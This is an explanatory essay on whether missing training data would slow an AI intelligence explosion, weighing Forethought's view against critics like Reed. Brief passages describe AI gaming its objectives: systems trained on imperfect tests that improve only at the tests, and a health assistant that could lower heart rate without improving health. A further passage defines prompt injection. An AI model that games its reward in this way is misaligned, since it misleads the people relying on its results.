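The distinction is sound, and AlphaZero used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. But each of those games came with an exact simulator, fixed rules and an automatic score. When researchers moved to games that lacked one of the five properties, they had to change the algorithm. MuZero had to learn to predict the results of its moves, AlphaStar needed human games and a league of opponents, and DORA needed a different kind of search. Researchers made these changes and could test each one on the real game. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that an algorithm can move between environments with the same properties, but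 much weaker evidence that it can move from a data centre to a hospital.

AlphaZero learned each game from scratch and needed tens of millions of practice games every time, so it also doesn't show that an algorithm can learn from little experience. Forethought's argument requires an algorithm that both works in a new field and needs little data there.

The Transformer is a better example of transfer, since recognising images has little in common with predicting text, but it needed a large dataset in each new field. Only the human brain both transfers widely and learns from little data, and it is hard to generalise from one case. Forethought points out that AI companies would have an advantage over evolution, which did not select for skill at physics. The companies could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, test it on World of Warcraft, accounting software and a few real-world jobs,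 and try again if it failed.

### Three kinds of missing data

Forethought's essay also asks whether a shortage of training data could stop the explosion before it produces such an algorithm. It distinguishes between three kinds of shortage:

| Shortage | What is missing | Expected effect on the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind the company already has | Little, because better software gets the same ability from less data |
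| Quality | Data that shows the same skills at a higher level | A slowdown once data have to be better than people can supply |
| Coverage | Data on skills that the existing data don't show | A slowdown when AI invents techniques that nobody has written about |

Forethought calls the limit on quality the "human-quality ceiling", which is roughly the best data that people can provide or that a company can easily derive from things people have built. Recorded expert demonstrations are close to this ceiling, as are exercises in which a model must rebuild a complicated program that people wrote. Companies now pay well for such data. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as examples.

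To improve beyond the level of human experts, an AI system would have to make better examples than any it had seen, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training on the result. AlphaGo Zero did this with its search. Forethought expects the same approach to work elsewhere, but to take more resources than collecting what experts already know.

This matters for forecasts because many of them extend the trend in "algorithmic progress", the rate at which developers reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Forethought thinks a large part of that trend may come from better data. If so, forecasts that assume the trend will continue overestimate the speed of progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring how much of the progress comes from data.

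The shortage of coverage leads to what Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Models learned to use the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, questions and programs, as well as the paper that introduced it. If AI invents a replacement, none of this material will exist for it. A few write-ups won't be enough, because language models learn from at least 100,000 times as much text as a person ever takes in. AI systems doing research could therefore match people at the techniques they inherited but do worse with the ones they invent.

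In Epoch AI's test, Claude Fable 5 couldn't match a new training method even when it could read the paper describing it. This single failure could have other causes, but it is the kind of difficulty the paradigm tax would produce. A company could deal with this difficulty by having AI write a large and varied collection of examples for each new technique, or by improving how models learn from only a few.

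### Would missing data stop the acceleration?

Forethought counts the explosion as starting when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. AI and people working together might then supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for about half of research progress and computation for the rest, software would improve about three times (√10) as fast. Forethought stresses that these numbers are very rough.

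Progress keeps accelerating after that only if each step takes less time than the one before. In Forethought's example, AI needs four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a lack of data makes every step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and 1.5 months. Both finish later, but the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

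More generally, let T(n) be the length of step n when data are plentiful, and c(n) the factor by which missing data lengthen it. Progress accelerates as long as

c(n+1) · T(n+1) < c(n) · T(n)

If c is the same for every step, it cancels out, and missing data can't affect whether progress accelerates. But c could also grow. This table adds a third step to Forethought's example, again four times as fast as the one before it, and gives the length of each step in months:

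| Effect of missing data | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Starts at 50% longer, and c doubles with each step | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Starts at 50% longer, and c quadruples with each step | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The acceleration continues even if c doubles with each step, and stops only if c grows as fast as the research would otherwise speed up. Forethought's conclusion is therefore fairly robust, provided that the steps would shorten so sharply without the shortage. If each step would otherwise be only 20% shorter than the last, 25% growth in c per step would be enough to stop the acceleration.

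Forethought thinks that c stays constant because no step above the human ceiling can draw on human data, so the lack of it hurts every step equally. But the tests, examples and marking guides that people made may fit each new system less well than they fit the one before. R-Zero's labels for its own mathematics questions became less accurate with every round. This shows how c might grow, although R-Zero was a small system with no outside check, and an AI company could run real experiments.

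Forethought also considers the opposite possibility, that progress would accelerate more than expected once companies were past the ceiling. If good data have been getting gradually harder to find as companies approach the ceiling, the scarcity is already slowing progress, and that slowdown would then end. Forethought finds this less likely than a single slowdown at the ceiling.

Computation could be a bigger obstacle than data. Models of an explosion often use a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. With a fixed amount of hardware, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Some new methods work well only in larger training runs, and a company couldn't keep enlarging its runs without more hardware. If this limit halved the rate of progress, an r of 1.5 would fall to 0.75 and there would be no explosion. Forethought accepts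 that this could "very plausibly" happen.

Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion. It is much less confident about the period before the explosion, and thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. A reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter suggests that the two periods may not be separable. The reader argues that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, so an explosion may be impossible until AI learns from as few examples as people do. Forethought replies that people would keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce, and that AI working alone could make up for its weakness in those parts with constant checking and its strengths elsewhere.

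### Skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, thinks missing data will matter far more. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that automating AI research won't quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

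According to Reed, training a language model for most jobs is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. The internet is full of advice on how to negotiate, but has few step-by-step records of negotiations and how they turned out. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the program itself. For jobs where no such records exist, learning more efficiently from data doesn't help.

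Most jobs lack somewhere for an AI system to practise and get a reliable score. If they had that, the lack of records of human work might not matter much, since AlphaZero didn't need records of human games.

Reed doubts that AI in a data centre could build such a place. A product's sales depend on the preferences of millions of people, which often become known only when they decide whether to buy it, so nobody can put those preferences into a simulator beforehand. Also, an AI system that trains on imperfect tests may improve only at the tests. Reed notes that on SWE-bench's software problems, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept.

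Reed also replies directly to the argument from AlphaZero. To find an algorithm that learns well in the real world, AI researchers have to be able to tell which of two algorithms learns better there, and they can't do that without real problems to test them on. Evolution had such problems from the start. Forethought's plan to test algorithms on many kinds of digital task would answer this objection only if doing well on those tasks predicts doing well elsewhere.

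*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that Reed sees the same problem within AI research. Researchers need to choose good experiments, coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in their heads, or depends on studies that nobody has done yet. In chip-making, Reed argues, even if everyone at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work, it would take months to collect enough data for a first attempt, which would probably fail. Reed expects such delays to add up to several years. Chip-making matters less for Forethought's scenario, which doesn't need new hardware, but the other skills matter just as much.

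Forethought is more optimistic about AI research because an AI company has full access to the work it wants to automate. The company can watch its AI systems fail at real research, work out why, and have people and AI create exercises that target the weakness. For work beyond AI research, Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording themselves at one job for four months would produce about 300 years of experience. It admits that many companies may refuse to share data that give them an edge over competitors.

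Building good exercises still depends on scarce experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes training environments for several leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. This work requires experts in attacking AI systems, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are too few of them to hire. He warned that trying to go too fast will "just produce slop". He sells these environments, so he benefits somewhat if they are hard to make. In software, models have already made useful exercises for themselves by planting bugs in real code, but they relied on projects and tests that people had written.

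### When practice is slow and dangerous

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of slow progress. As Transformer describes their case study, the cars followed a similar path to AlphaZero's, but it took decades instead of hours. A car can't crash millions of times to learn what to avoid, and its developers have to make sure each version is safe before it gathers more experience.

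Optimists answer that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so a better learning algorithm could need far less practice than today's cars do. The 20 hours leave out the more than 15 years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move. Still, the example shows that learning to drive doesn't have to take millions of hours of driving.

Learning faster wouldn't remove the need for testing, though. Suppose human drivers have a serious crash once every million miles on average. However little practice a new self-driving car needed, it would have to cover about three million miles without a serious crash before its developers could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe. They may have to start again after a major change to its software. We give teenagers a licence after a short test because we have long experience of how people who pass it go on to drive, but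 we would have no such experience with a new learning algorithm.

Self-driving cars are a better guide to how quickly AI could take over work in the physical world than to how quickly it could improve itself. A failed training run wastes money but rarely hurts anyone, and a company can run many at once. The driving precedent would apply to AI research if developers had to check each new system carefully for dangerous behaviour before using it to build the next.

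### The bet on learning from experience

Silver and Sutton are among the strongest supporters of learning without human data, but they don't claim that AlphaZero has shown how to do it in the real world. They write that agents of this kind never moved from simulations with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones.

They would replace game scores with real-world measurements. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials could learn from strength tests. A neural network would choose which measurements count towards a user's goal, and the user's feedback would correct it. People would then judge the results instead of approving each action in advance.

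When a system learns from measured results instead of human ratings, people can't hold it back by rejecting ideas they don't understand. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, recalls a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol that expert commentators thought was a mistake but that proved important to its win. Human graders would probably have trained the program not to play it. But a low heart rate, unlike a win in Go, is only a rough sign of success, so a system rewarded for lowering a user's heart rate could learn to do so without improving the user's health.

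Learning from the world also takes time. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug needs lengthy trials, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement. On this point, these two leading advocates of learning from experience are closer to Reed than to those who expect everything to happen inside a data centre.

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence. According to Kahn, the company raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest-ever seed round (a start-up's first major funding). Silver wants AI to learn by acting in simulated worlds and to discover things no human has written down. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, reported in September that the company was ten months old and had no product. Three of its six new "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which relied heavily on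 human games. The funding shows that investors trust Silver's record, but it isn't evidence that the approach works outside games.

Sutton, who distrusts simulators, has since co-founded a different company, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital, it aims to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. So Sutton and David Silver, who together wrote the best-known case for learning from experience, now seem to disagree about whether simulated experience is good enough.

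### How much real-world testing would it take?

Forethought and Reed disagree in the same way. Both accept that a learning algorithm discovered in a data centre would need some testing in the real world. Forethought expects a small amount to be enough, because an algorithm that can handle very different digital tasks will probably handle physical ones too. Reed expects real problems to be needed throughout, because without them nobody could tell which changes to the algorithm were improvements.

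An intelligence explosion would be much slower if every improvement needed a real-world trial before work on the next could start. Suppose it takes 20 successive improvements to reach an algorithm that learns as well as a person, AI researchers need two weeks to find each one, and a trial takes three months. If only the final version needs a trial, the whole process takes about a year. If every version needs one, it takes almost six years, and making the AI researchers twice as fast would save less than five months.

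We can't tell from AlphaZero which of these is closer to the truth. Its practice games followed the same rules as its matches, so it never had to transfer skills from a simulation to a task that differed from it.
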